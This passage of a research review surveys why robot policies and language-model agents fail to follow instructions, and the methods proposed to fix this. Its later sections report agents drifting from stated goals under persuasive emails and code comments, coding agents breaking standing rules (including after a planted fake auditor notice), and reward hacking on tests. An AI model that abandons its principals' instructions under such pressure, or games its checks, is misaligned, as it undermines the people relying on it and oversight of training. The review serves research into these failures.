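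Vision-language models also learn from images, which show keys of many colours. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, gave three such models a nonsense word with a few examples, much as Hill and colleagues had done with "dax". The models generally extended the word by shape more than by colour, which is a useful default for new words. They did so especially when the examples were pictures. In written examples, mentioning the colour before the shape made the models rely more on colour.

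This default resembles the human one, but its boundaries are looser. *Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) asked five models and 30 people whether a new name still applied to an object after a series of changes. Changes in shape and parts affected both groups' answers most. After ten rounds of deforming an object or removing its parts, people rated the name below 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, while most models still rated it between 4 and 6. The models were also reluctant to use a new name for a familiar object such as a chair. This may protect a pretrained meaning from a few misleading examples in a prompt, but it may not protect it from fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights.

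*Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov et al., 2025) compares OpenVLA with the vision-language model it was built from. OpenVLA had to put a carrot on whichever board showed a named shape, colour or symbol, while the original model only had to say where that board was. OpenVLA did much worse in nearly every category, and worst on symbols such as traffic signs and arrows. It matched the original model only on colours. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning on robot data preserves knowledge of colour because colour is useful for controlling the arm. If so, fine-tuning may weaken the knowledge of shapes that would stop a policy from treating "key" as a word for red things. But acting is harder than answering a question, even with a carrot that is easy to grasp, so lost knowledge may not explain the whole difference.

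Poor answers can also make a model seem to have lost more knowledge than it has. In *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026), Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues report that π0.5 answered 8.2% of a standard set of questions about images correctly, compared with 53.8% for PaliGemma, the vision-language model behind the π series. But its garbled descriptions of scenes contained relevant words such as "kitchen pan". When the researchers blended some of PaliGemma's weights back in, accuracy rose to 48.7%, and success on three LIBERO suites stayed at about 88% to 93%. Learning to move an arm therefore doesn't have to destroy this knowledge, though success on familiar tasks doesn't show that the blended policy uses it to follow instructions. *Actions as Language* (2025) tries to prevent the damage by describing robot movements in ordinary words, so that the fine-tuning data resemble the model's earlier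 training data.

A better test of whether a word still refers to its object is to move the object and see whether attention from the word follows it. Zhang and colleagues found that it does in PaliGemma and π0.5. In π0.5, attention from the object's name to the moved object was 6.4 times the average across the image. In π0, it was 0.8 times the average, and blocking the direct route never led that policy to the moved object. π0 and π0-FAST had lost the connection during general robot training, before they were fine-tuned on LIBERO. π0.5 was trained on language tasks alongside robot data, which may have protected the connection, but the policies differ in other ways too.

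Even π0.5 did not keep every name equally well connected to its object. The alphabet soup and the butter each received more attention from their own name than from any other name in the scene, but the BBQ sauce always received more attention from some other object's name than from its own.

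## Methods that make a policy depend on its instruction

Researchers have tried to strengthen the effect of instructions by changing the training data, by training a policy to move before it receives any language, by amplifying the instruction's effect while the robot acts, and by making it harder for the policy to rely on correlated cues instead. Most of these methods reuse existing recordings because new demonstrations are expensive. These methods mainly address policies that ignore their instructions.

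### More than one task per scene

Because an instruction can add at most H(l | s) of information to what the scene provides in training, the simplest remedy is to record several tasks in each scene, so that the scene no longer identifies the task. Lian and colleagues recommend this as the long-term solution. The designer then doesn't have to know whether the policy would otherwise rely on the layout, background or camera angle. But the extra demonstrations are costly, and Lian and colleagues expect shortcuts to persist wherever part of a larger dataset still has one task per scene.

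Adding labels is easier than adding demonstrations. *CAST* (2025) gives existing data counterfactual labels, which pair a scene with a task other than the recorded one. A navigation policy trained without them largely ignored language. It could "move between the rows of chairs", because avoiding collisions led it there anyway, but it struggled to reach named objects. In manipulation scenes with several plausible tasks, a policy trained without the labels often wavered between tasks, and one trained with them succeeded twice as often. Kondoh, Ota and colleagues (2026), in *CounterAlign*, object that writing the labels requires a large vision-language model, which is costly and brings in that model's weaknesses in spatial reasoning.

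CounterAlign needs only the original demonstrations. Behaviour cloning gives a policy examples of right actions but none of wrong ones. A recording of an arm reaching for a bowl becomes an example of a wrong action once it is paired with "pick up the bottle". Kondoh and colleagues turn such mismatches into a reward:

1. A matching classifier learns to tell recorded combinations of instruction, image and movement from altered ones, in which a program has swapped in another instruction or movement from the dataset. The program avoids swaps that are so similar to the original that they might still be correct, and swaps so different that they would be too easy to detect.
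2. If the program swaps both the instruction and the movement, the new pair may fit together, so the classifier treats it as unlabelled instead of wrong.
3. An expert classifier learns to tell the demonstrator's movements from the policy's own, which keeps the policy close to what the demonstrator did.
4. The reward combines the two classifiers' outputs, with a weight w between 0 and 1: r = (1 − w) log D_expert + w log D_match.
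5. Reinforcement learning on the recordings estimates which demonstrated movements earn more than expected, and the policy copies those with greater weight.

Kondoh and colleagues applied this method to π0.5 and tested it on LIBERO-PRO, which includes tests that change the task in a familiar scene. Average success across the four suites rose from 25% to 41%. In the individual suites, it rose from 55% to 63%, from 10% to 26%, from 17% to 46% and from 17% to 29%. The mismatched pairs account for only part of the gain, since the same reinforcement learning without relabelling averaged 31%.

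The last step may explain why so many failures remain. It reweights the demonstrations, but the policy still copies each movement under its original instruction. If each scene in the recordings has only one task, reweighting doesn't change that, and a policy that ignores its instruction can still fit the data.

### Learning to move before receiving language

Xu and colleagues, who derived the bound for robot policies, use it to motivate training in two stages. They split the policy into two factors:

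π(a | s, l) ∝ π_vision(a | s) × L(l | s, a)

The first factor gives the actions that make sense in the scene, and the second measures how well each action fits the instruction. For grasping, a pretrained vision-only model proposes many ways to grip the objects in view. This model stays frozen while a second network learns to choose among the proposals using the instruction. If the vision-only model has already extracted everything the images reveal about the action, the second network can lower the loss further only by using the instruction.

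Given the state s, knowing the instruction l can reduce the average uncertainty about the action a by only I(a; l | s). If this quantity is zero in the training data, two-stage training gives the policy no reason to use the instruction.

Withholding instructions at the start of training might also protect the vision-language model's existing abilities. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *APT* that, because the part of a VLA that outputs movements starts from random weights, it quickly learns to rely on the images, and the resulting training updates degrade the vision-language model's language abilities. They first train this part with images but no instructions, keeping the vision-language model frozen. They then double the number of layers in this part, add instructions, and train everything together. Adjustable gates control how strongly the vision-language model's features enter each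 layer.

Xu and colleagues isolated the effect of this training order in a simulated pick-and-place task with random layouts and camera angles. Two-stage training raised the success rate from 56% to 84% with unfamiliar objects and from 66% to 92% with unfamiliar containers. Blocking the harmful updates without the vision-only stage gave 58% and 40%, respectively.

APT lets the policy learn from images first, yet the policy ends up following instructions better. This is somewhat surprising because in Xie and Alanwar's experiment with the coloured tag, the policy seemed to rely on whichever cue it could use sooner. One possible explanation is that APT's large pretraining dataset contains enough different tasks that the images alone don't determine which one to do. Without that pretraining, the method did significantly worse with unfamiliar objects. The random layouts in the pick-and-place task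 also gave the policy some reason to use the instruction regardless.

Lian and colleagues' method, LangForce, trains a vision-only and a full version of the policy at the same time, using the same vision-language model. Both versions pass information to the movement module through 64 learned tokens. In the vision-only version these tokens come before the instruction, so they can't draw on it, and in the full version they come after it. Besides copying the demonstrations, training increases

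log p(l | s, a) − log p(l | s)

which is large when the action makes the instruction easier to guess than the images alone do. The robot uses only the full version, so the method doesn't slow it down.

In the implementation, though, the tokens that stand in for the action in this formula come from the vision-only version, so they can't contain information about the instruction that the images lack. The benefit may instead come from continuing to train the model to predict text. Lian and colleagues report that the LangForce model could still hold a coherent conversation after robot training, while their baseline could not.

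Whatever the cause, success with LangForce rose from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv, a set of simulated tasks that look different from the training data. The learned tokens alone accounted for 2.3 points of that gain. On RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, success rose from 47.8% to 52.6%, but a policy trained without language reached 44.7%, so the test requires little use of instructions. A real-robot test with four vegetables is more informative, because all the demonstrations came from the same scene. In that test, LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 trials and the baseline in 71.

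Xu and colleagues compared the methods on LIBERO-PRO. Some tests change the object named in the instruction, and others keep the instruction but swap the objects' positions. The table shows their results averaged over the four suites.

| Policy | Instruction names a different object | Objects swapped, same instruction |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1% | 21% |
| LangForce | 21% | 7% |
| APT | 28% | 27% |

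LangForce did much better than π0.5 when the instruction changed and much worse when the objects moved. Xu and colleagues suggest that it relies so heavily on language that it neglects the visual information it needs to adapt. One would expect this result if training strengthened a link between a word and a remembered place. But the three policies also differ in design and pretraining, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. Results for the same baseline also vary widely. Kondoh and colleagues' copy of π0.5 averaged 25% when the task changed, while Xu and colleagues' averaged 1%.

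### Amplifying the instruction when the robot acts

Guidance leaves the trained policy as it is. At each step, the program computes one movement with the instruction and another without it, and exaggerates the difference:

a = a_vision + ω(a_full − a_vision)

With ω = 1, this is the ordinary policy. If the vision-only movement is 10 cm to the right and the full policy's movement is 4 cm to the right, ω = 1.5 gives 10 + 1.5 × (4 − 10) = 1 cm to the right, and ω = 3 gives 8 cm to the left. If the instruction doesn't change the movement, no value of ω can help.

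Fang and colleagues call their version Counterfactual Action Guidance. The vision-only movement can come from the same policy given a blank instruction, which requires no training, or from a separate policy fine-tuned without language. The separate policy generally worked better, perhaps because a blank instruction is unlike anything in the original policy's training. The table shows the effect of guidance in LIBERO-CF, where the unguided policies mostly did the familiar task.

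| Policy | Completed instructed task | Completed familiar task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% → 2.1% | 78.6% → 41.0% |
| π0 | 9.6% → 10.4% | 45.0% → 25.8% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% → 21.7% | 60.9% → 36.2% |

Guidance was much better at stopping the familiar task than at producing the instructed one. For π0.5, the completion rate fell by 24.7 percentage points on the familiar task and rose by only 8.5 on the instructed task, so in many trials the robot completed neither. Part of the problem was skill, since π0.5 touched the instructed object in 46.3% of trials, up from 30.8%. But it still touched the familiar object more often, in 52.2% of trials. A higher ω reduced the familiar task's influence further but made the movements less accurate. Fang and colleagues chose 1.5 for π0 and π0.5, and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which responded less to instructions.

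In trials with a real robot arm, guidance and extra demonstrations worked best together. After two demonstrations of picking up the left cup, guidance raised π0.5's success from four of ten trials to eight, but it made no difference without demonstrations. For placing a cup on a plate, guidance raised success from three trials to eight even without demonstrations, so the policy probably already had the skill.

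Image generators that use this kind of guidance usually learn both predictions in one model, by training with the text removed at random. When Fang and colleagues tried this with π0.5, success on the instructed tasks in CF-Spatial fell from 24.4% to 3.7%, apparently because training without the text further weakened the policy's use of instructions. Guidance also increased the time needed to compute a short sequence of movements from 80 to about 130 milliseconds, and the separate vision-only policy nearly doubled the memory required.

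*Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines nearly the same formula with training on paraphrased instructions. Guidance alone didn't help π0.5 with new combinations of familiar objects and goals, where average success went from 49.7% to 48.0%. Training on paraphrases alone raised it to 55.7%. With a blank instruction, guidance raised success from 50.1% to 70.5%, which Zhan and colleagues count as robustness. But a robot with a blank instruction can succeed only by doing the task that the scene suggests, and doing that in a conflict test would be a failure.

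### Removing the correlate, and testing with crossed cues

The remaining methods try to make the correlate unusable. Researchers have tested them by creating a correlate on purpose. During training, task A always comes with cue A, such as a camera angle, and task B with cue B. At test time, the researchers swap the cues, so the robot gets the instruction for task A with cue B and vice versa. Since they chose the cue, they can measure the correlate rate directly.

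*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) proposes task scrubbing. The method attaches a small classifier to the part of the policy that processes images and trains it to identify the task from the image features alone. The image-processing part receives the opposite training signal, which changes its features to make the classifier do worse. The method needs a label for each demonstration's task but no label for the cue. A weight w sets how much this signal counts relative to the loss for copying movements.

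The name "scrubbing" is slightly misleading, because after training, Gerigk and colleagues could still identify the task from the image features with a new classifier. They think scrubbing works because the features keep changing during training, so the part of the policy that controls movement can't rely on them as it can on the instruction, which stays the same.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, train the policy to predict features that don't vary with the "domain", meaning things like camera angle, lighting and background. Their method, DILL, alters robot recordings in these respects. One encoder learns to give two altered versions of the same clip similar codes, so its codes have to reflect what happens in the clip. Another learns to give different clips similar codes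 if they have the same alteration, so its codes reflect the domain. A further loss discourages the two encoders' codes from overlapping. The policy then learns to predict the first encoder's code for the next few moments. It chooses its movements using this prediction and a summary of the current scene from which training has removed domain information. The encoders are needed only during training.

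The table shows both rates in crossed tests before and after repair. SmolVLA-V1 is a small policy that Gerigk and colleagues built by giving SmolVLA an older vision-language model.

| Policy and repair | Cue paired with the task in training | Correlate rate | Instructed-task rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, scrubbing | Camera angle | 99% → 0% | 0% → 48% |
| π0.5, scrubbing | Camera angle | 100% → 28% | 0% → 28% |
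| SmolVLA-V1, scrubbing | Camera angle | 45% → 0% | 4% → 64% |
| π0, scrubbing | Background colour | 100% → 0% | 0% → 62% |
| π0.5, scrubbing | Background colour | 100% → 39% | 0% → 39% |
| SmolVLA-V1, scrubbing | Cup colour and a towel, real robot | 100% → 0% | 0% → 100% |
| DILL | Camera angle | 73% → 5% | 0% → 58% |
| DILL | Target colour and camera angle, real robot | 47% → 0% | 30% → 80% |

These are the largest repairs any of the methods achieved. Before repair, π0 and π0.5 almost always did the task that matched an irrelevant cue, the camera angle, even though every training instruction had named its task correctly.

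Results varied between training runs, which the averages don't show. With the camera cue, scrubbing worked for π0.5 in two of three runs, but in the third the policy still followed the cue about 90% of the time. Scrubbing also lowered π0.5's success on ordinary, uncrossed tests from 66% to 45% with the camera cue and from 97% to 57% with the background cue, so some of what it disrupts is evidently useful for the task.

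A policy can ignore the cue and still fail to follow the instruction. The original SmolVLA never did the cue's task in the crossed camera tests, but it completed the instructed task in only 10% of them. Scrubbing raised that to 73%, so it improved more than the choice between the two goals. Gerigk and colleagues also tried simply penalising attention to the images. By their measure, the instruction then accounted for over 90% of the influence on which task the policy represented. Yet π0 still followed the cue in 68% of crossed tests and π0.5 in 79%, so measuring the instruction's influence inside the network can't replace a conflict test.

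DILL's gains on crossed tests depended on its invariant features. When Kim and colleagues trained the base policy on the same altered recordings without the new losses, it still followed the camera cue in 69% of crossed tests and completed the instructed task in 2%. A version that predicted future values of ordinary image features followed the cue in 65%. A version with the invariant features but no prediction followed it in only 3% and completed the instructed task in 62%, slightly better than the full method. Prediction mainly helped on ordinary tests, where it raised success from 50% to 66%.

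### Whether the designer must know the correlate

DILL requires the designer to anticipate at least the type of correlate, because the encoders learn to disregard only the kinds of variation that the designer puts into the recordings. They did generalize somewhat, since on a real robot the policy also worked well with moving backgrounds and cast shadows, which weren't among the added variations. But Kim and colleagues point out that the method doesn't cover correlates such as object layouts, starting positions, how often each task occurs, or a demonstrator's style.

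Scrubbing, as Gerigk and colleagues used it, still required knowing which cue to cross, because they chose the weight w separately for each policy, partly from its results on crossed tests. Training the classifier seems not to require this knowledge, since it can pick up any visual feature that predicts the task. The researchers say that how to set w from ordinary data alone is an open problem.

The other methods don't require knowing in advance which feature correlates with the task. Adding a second task in the same scene means that the scene's fixed features can't indicate which task to do, and a vision-only policy picks up whatever cues the images contain without anyone having to identify them. The table shows this alongside the failure that remains. For APT, it compares separately built policies instead of one policy before and after repair.

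| Method | Must the designer know the correlate? | Instructed-task rate | Correlate rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterAlign | No | 25% → 41% | Not measured |
| APT, compared with π0.5 | No | 1% → 28% | Not measured |
| Guidance, π0.5 | No | 13% → 22% | 36% |
| Scrubbing, π0.5, camera cue | To set the weight | 0% → 28% | 28% |
| DILL, camera cue | Yes, by type | 0% → 58% | 5% |

The rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The crossed experiments were easier in one respect, because a camera angle or a towel doesn't affect how to do the task, so a policy loses little by ignoring it. Neither scrubbing nor DILL has been tested in a crossed experiment where the robot also needs the correlate to do the task, as it needs the layout in LIBERO-Object. Gerigk and colleagues also used only two tasks at a time.

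None of these methods checks whether the policy links words to the right things, and some could strengthen a wrong link. For example, a copy of π0.5 might have linked "butter" to the place where the butter stood in training. It would then move towards the scene's usual object when given no instruction, and towards the butter's old place when told to "pick up the butter". Guidance amplifies the difference between these two movements, so it would push the robot more strongly towards the old place. CounterAlign's mismatched pairs would not correct the link either, because they come from the same recordings, in which the butter was always in that place.

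## Language models given an instruction beside ambiguous examples or familiar cues

Language models are the agents best suited to goals stated in words, because they learn the words in pretraining and can act by writing instead of moving an arm. Developers also train most of them on many different instructions paired with good responses, a process called instruction tuning. In this training, the same article may come with a request to summarise it, translate it or list the people in it, so a model that ignored the request would do badly.

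The remaining premise is that nothing else outweighs the instruction. Researchers can test this without further training by changing only the prompt. Any competing influence then comes from either the model's earlier training or the rest of the prompt.

### Sixteen examples that fit two rules

A language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. Such examples can be as ambiguous as the original CoinRun levels. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) wrote prompts with 16 texts, each labelled 0 or 1. In one case, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for the sentiment or for the topic. The two rules gave different labels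 for the test texts, which included positive restaurant reviews. Every answer fitted exactly one rule, so the rates at which answers fitted each rule add up to 100%, and a rate of 50% means the model had no overall preference.

The researchers tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 in January 2023, a base model and an instruction-tuned model. In each set of texts, one rule was the usual task, such as judging sentiment or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The other rule was less usual, such as the topic, the length or the final punctuation mark. Without further guidance, both models were strongly biased towards sentiment over most of the alternatives. On pairs of sentences, the tuned model tended to follow the usual task, while the base model tended to use shallow features such as shared words.

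Si and colleagues then tried four ways of pointing the models to the less usual rule. In the first, they described the feature at the top of the prompt and instructed the model to use it. In the second, they replaced the labels 0 and 1 with meaningful words, such as "short" and "long". In the third, they followed each example with the reason for its label, such as that the review ended with an exclamation mark. In the fourth, they replaced half of the examples with ones that fitted only the less usual rule. The table shows how often the models followed that rule, averaged over all the tasks.

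| Addition to the prompt | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Instruction | 44.5% (−2.4) | 54.7% (+24.2) |
| Label words | 62.5% (+15.6) | 54.9% (+24.4) |
| Explanations | 61.2% (+14.3) | 64.3% (+33.8) |
| Disambiguating examples | 65.5% (+18.6) | 51.6% (+21.1) |

The instruction did not help the base model at all, even though the model had learned English from an enormous amount of text. Label words and explanations did help, so the model could use the meanings of words when they were part of the pattern it was continuing. A model can therefore know the words of an instruction without treating it as something to carry out, and much of the tendency to carry out instructions seems to come from instruction tuning.

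A one-sentence instruction to use the other rule shifted the tuned model toward that rule slightly more than eight examples that contradicted the usual one. Even with the instruction, the model followed the other rule in only 54.7% of tests and the usual rule in the remaining 45.3%.

### Why some preferences resisted

An idealised calculation shows how an instruction can be clear and still lose. Let A be the usual rule, B the rule that the instruction l names, and D the examples. If the wording of the instruction depends only on the rule, Bayes' rule gives

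P(B | D, l) / P(A | D, l) = [P(l | B) / P(l | A)] × [P(B) / P(A)]

The examples fit both rules equally well, so they don't affect which rule the model favors. That depends on the strength of the instruction and the model's initial preference. If the model starts by treating rule A as 20 times as likely as rule B, an instruction that is 10 times as likely under B still leaves A ahead by 2 to 1.

Real models do not follow this calculation. Eight examples that contradict A should nearly rule it out, however strong the initial preference for it, yet they left the tuned model close to 50%. Si and colleagues suggest that in-context learning works partly by recognising a task the model has already learned, instead of inferring a rule from the examples. A prompt full of film reviews looks like a sentiment task, and a few odd labels may not change that. They leave open how pretraining produces these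 preferences.

The effects also varied widely between features. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the usual task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. An instruction to classify by genre instead, separating government documents from fiction, raised the tuned model's use of genre from 28.7% to 70.7%, and label words raised it to 95.5%. An instruction to classify by length raised the use of length only from 27.3% to 34.1%, and an instruction to classify by shared words lowered their use from 39.2% to 35.4%.

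The model may have scored low partly because it is poor at comparing lengths. But if it had tried to compare them and could only guess, it would have scored about 50%. Its score of 34% suggests that it was often still doing the usual task.

### Familiar tasks in newer models

Later work has tested models newer than GPT-3 with related designs. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025), the prompt told the model to classify reviews as positive or negative, but the examples had the labels swapped. Llama 3.1 8B, an instruction-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, classified over 90% of reviews correctly without examples. With eight swapped examples, it gave the swapped label to 52.6% of the reviews in one collection and 51.6% in another. Guessing between the two labels would produce similar figures, so the results are clearer evidence that the examples disrupted the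 instructed task than that the model adopted a new one. It is also unclear what a user who wrote such a prompt would want.

No such doubt arises when the prompt contains no examples and the instruction plainly asks for something unusual. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) told Qwen3.5 models of five sizes to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, to report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or to give twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. They measured the correlate rate, here how often a model still gave the ordinary answer, counting only questions it answered correctly under an ordinary instruction. The table shows this rate for one collection of questions per task, averaged over three wordings of the instruction.

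| Parameters | Told to choose a wrong option | Told to reverse the sentiment | Told to double the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 80% | 94% | 61% |
| 2 billion | 92% | 84% | 22% |
| 4 billion | 36% | 37% | 20% |
| 9 billion | 20% | 50% | 5% |
| 27 billion | 0.5% | 9% | 18% |

The smallest models mostly did the familiar task, much as the robot policies did in LIBERO. The largest model mostly followed the instruction, although it was worse at doubling than the model a third of its size. The two smallest models solved fewer than one in ten of these arithmetic problems, so their figures in the last column come from only a few cases.

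In the middle of the range, results depended heavily on the instruction's wording. On a collection of financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model gave the ordinary answer 57% of the time, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings of the same instruction. A tester who tried only one wording could have concluded that the model nearly always obeys or that it hardly ever does.

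Farajidizaji and Raina also switched off the models' ability to reason before answering, which may have made the familiar answer harder to avoid. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) compared models with and without such reasoning on 1,012 English and Chinese questions whose instructions go against common training habits, for example by forbidding comments in code or asking for a deliberately wrong answer. On the English questions, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 54.2% and the ordinary version 40.3%. The two versions also differ in their training, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 75.7%. When the instruction asked for wrong answers, o3-mini complied in 93.9% of cases and DeepSeek-V3.1, released the same year, in none.

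Reasoning can also lead a model back to the familiar task. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) altered well-known puzzles and mathematics problems so that the usual solution no longer worked, and reports that reasoning models often overrode the stated conditions and solved the familiar version. *BrainBench* (2026) found a similar failure in everyday questions. For example, walking to a nearby place is usually sensible, but not if the place is a car wash and the car has to get there too. Models averaged 40% on questions with an unstated physical constraint like this. In both cases the model fails to account for a fact about the situation, though its goal may be exactly what the user intended.

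A designer who knows the correlate can name it in the instruction. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) tested this on models that extract information about drug use from medical notes. When a note mentioned alcohol, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrongly reported drug use in 66% of cases. Telling the model not to assume drug use without evidence and to treat each factor separately reduced this to about 41%, so most of the errors remained. Telling it to reason step by step, without mentioning the correlate, reduced the rate to 34%.

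### A key that opens nothing

In these tests, the model gives one answer at a time. An agent has to keep to its goal over a series of actions, and the objects it meets on the way may suggest other goals. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through small mazes written out as text. They prompted it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible.

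In some mazes a locked door blocked the way, and the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key in place, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Overall, 97.2% of its moves were optimal, but 75% of the others took it towards the key. A wrong move chosen at random would often go towards the key too, so without a baseline the 75% is weak evidence that the key attracted the agent.

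In a third kind of maze, two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in identical mazes without a key. Taking the key added no steps, so choosing that route did not conflict with the instruction. The agent might also have favoured the route for reasons unrelated to the key. The comparison would be stronger if it included how often the agent took the same route when the key was absent.

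Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini predicted that a language agent would collect only as many keys as it needed, unlike the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained in mazes where keys were scarce. GPT-OSS-20B mostly behaved as predicted, leaving the useless key alone in 83% of runs in the mazes without a door. It took the key in the remaining runs, even though no one had rewarded it for collecting keys in these mazes. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the stated goal conflicts with associations from training, because keys usually mean progress in games, and that the model does not consistently suppress these associations.

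If so, a word's meaning can itself supply a correlate. Pretraining teaches a model that keys open doors, which helps it understand an instruction about keys, but also that people who find a key tend to take it. The prompt may also have contributed. Even for mazes that had no door, it explained how keys and doors work and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door. Replacing the key with an object that has no such associations, and dropping the explanation, would separate the two influences. The experiment also used only one fairly small model, at its lowest reasoning setting.

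### When the agent's own history competes with its goal

During a long task, an agent's prompt fills with its past actions and everything it has read. Goal drift is an agent's departure from its stated goal during such a task. The attraction to the key, the preference for sentiment and the habit of answering correctly all appear to come from training. A learned tendency should appear even when the agent has no history, while an effect of context should grow as the history gets longer and change if researchers substitute a different one.

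Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave four models the job of managing a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which holds the standing instructions, told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock served only one of these goals. As the run went on, the agent received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal but never directly told it to switch. The researchers measured the share φ of the available money that the agent put into stocks that fitted its goal, and compared it with a run without this pressure:

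drift = max(0, φ without pressure − φ with pressure)

If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the drift is 0.2. When the prompt only stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Drift fell sharply when the prompt added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should completely ignore the other. The longer prompt may have worked partly by removing an ambiguity. "Maximise profits" leaves unclear what to do when the fund's own stakeholders complain about pollution, and a human manager might reasonably consider their complaints.

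Training also played a part. While designing the messages, Arike and colleagues found that the most effective ones appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to show. For example, an email about how the agent could help pension funds caused more drift than a blunt demand.

A second experiment tested the effect of history more directly. The prompt gave the agent the goal of reducing emissions, but told it to pursue profits first as a means to that goal, then turn to emissions once the fund had reached a certain size. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted from the emissions goal afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only slightly after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. Agents were more likely to keep polluting stocks they already held than to buy new ones.

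Arike and colleagues tested whether the instruction might lose its influence because so much text separates it from the current step. They replaced the profit phase with one token repeated to the same length. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance alone explains little of it. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own past responses with random strings. Agents drifted more when there were more of these strings, since an agent that imitates them can't use its trading tools. Arike and colleagues call this result only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. It does fit the results with in-context examples, because an agent's record of its own actions is a long series of demonstrations, and after a profit phase they all demonstrate the wrong goal.

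In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other recent models showed practically no drift over 30 steps in the same simulation. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to the stated goal. The two models that drifted had kept to the goal when the history was their own, so their drift came from the context they took over.

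Menon and colleagues also edited the system prompt partway through a run, telling an agent that had pursued profits for 15 steps to reduce emissions instead. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B consistently kept pursuing profits. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before it acts usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models. This tests a conflict between an instruction and a habit that is only 15 steps old and exists only in the prompt.

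Some of what looked like drift came from the wording of the goal. When GPT-5 mini took over from GPT-4o mini, it followed its goal perfectly only if the prompt made clear that the budget included stocks the fund already held. Without that clarification, an agent could read the goal as applying only to new purchases. The effect of an inherited history also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency department, where the prompt told agents to rank insured patients first, most models recovered from a drifting history that would have misled several of them in the trading simulation.

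Learned tendencies and accumulated context can also reinforce each other. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 consecutive programming requests and a standing rule that favoured one value over another. One rule required the agent to export user records without anonymising them, which an agreement authorised. In some runs, the code included comments with arguments against the rule.

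Without the comments, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never broke this rule, so any preference for privacy was too weak on its own to outweigh the instruction. With the comments, both broke it often, GPT-5 mini almost every time. When the rule instead required anonymised records and the comments argued for raw data, both models followed the rule. The effect of the comments therefore depended heavily on whether they appealed to something the models had apparently learned to value. Grok Code Fast 1 showed the opposite pattern, giving up privacy under pressure from the comments.

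The history also affected whether models followed the rule. Under a rule that put efficiency ahead of security, with comments arguing for security, GPT-5 mini complied at first but broke the rule in every run by the ninth request. But some comments went beyond argument, and the most severe one in the privacy test was a notice that auditors had found a critical problem, the company faced large fines, and anonymisation was mandatory, effective immediately. An agent that believed this notice might conclude that its employer had changed the rule, and a human programmer who found it in the code would at least ask whether that was so.

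## Language models trained by reinforcement: instructions against rewarded behaviour

In the trading and coding simulations, whatever competed with the instruction came from the prompt or the model's general training. Many agents also have habits from being rewarded for finishing tasks. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument left out this kind of training, in which developers often use tasks that a program can check.

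Coding provides many such tasks. The model receives a specification (a written description of what the code should do) and a set of tests. Each test runs the code on one input and compares the result with the expected one. If all the tests pass, the model receives a reward, and training makes the outputs that led to it more likely.

Passing the tests correlates only imperfectly with meeting the specification. If the tests cover too few inputs, code that handles only those inputs also passes, and if a test contains a mistake, correct code fails. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that developers must design training tasks carefully to keep models from converging on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking or cheating.

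### A faulty check or a correct one

A model might learn to cheat in two ways. If the checks used in training rewarded cheating, the model learned specification gaming. If the checks passed only honest solutions, the model may still have learned to aim to pass the checks rather than meet the specification. That would be goal misgeneralization, since both goals had the same optimal policies in training.

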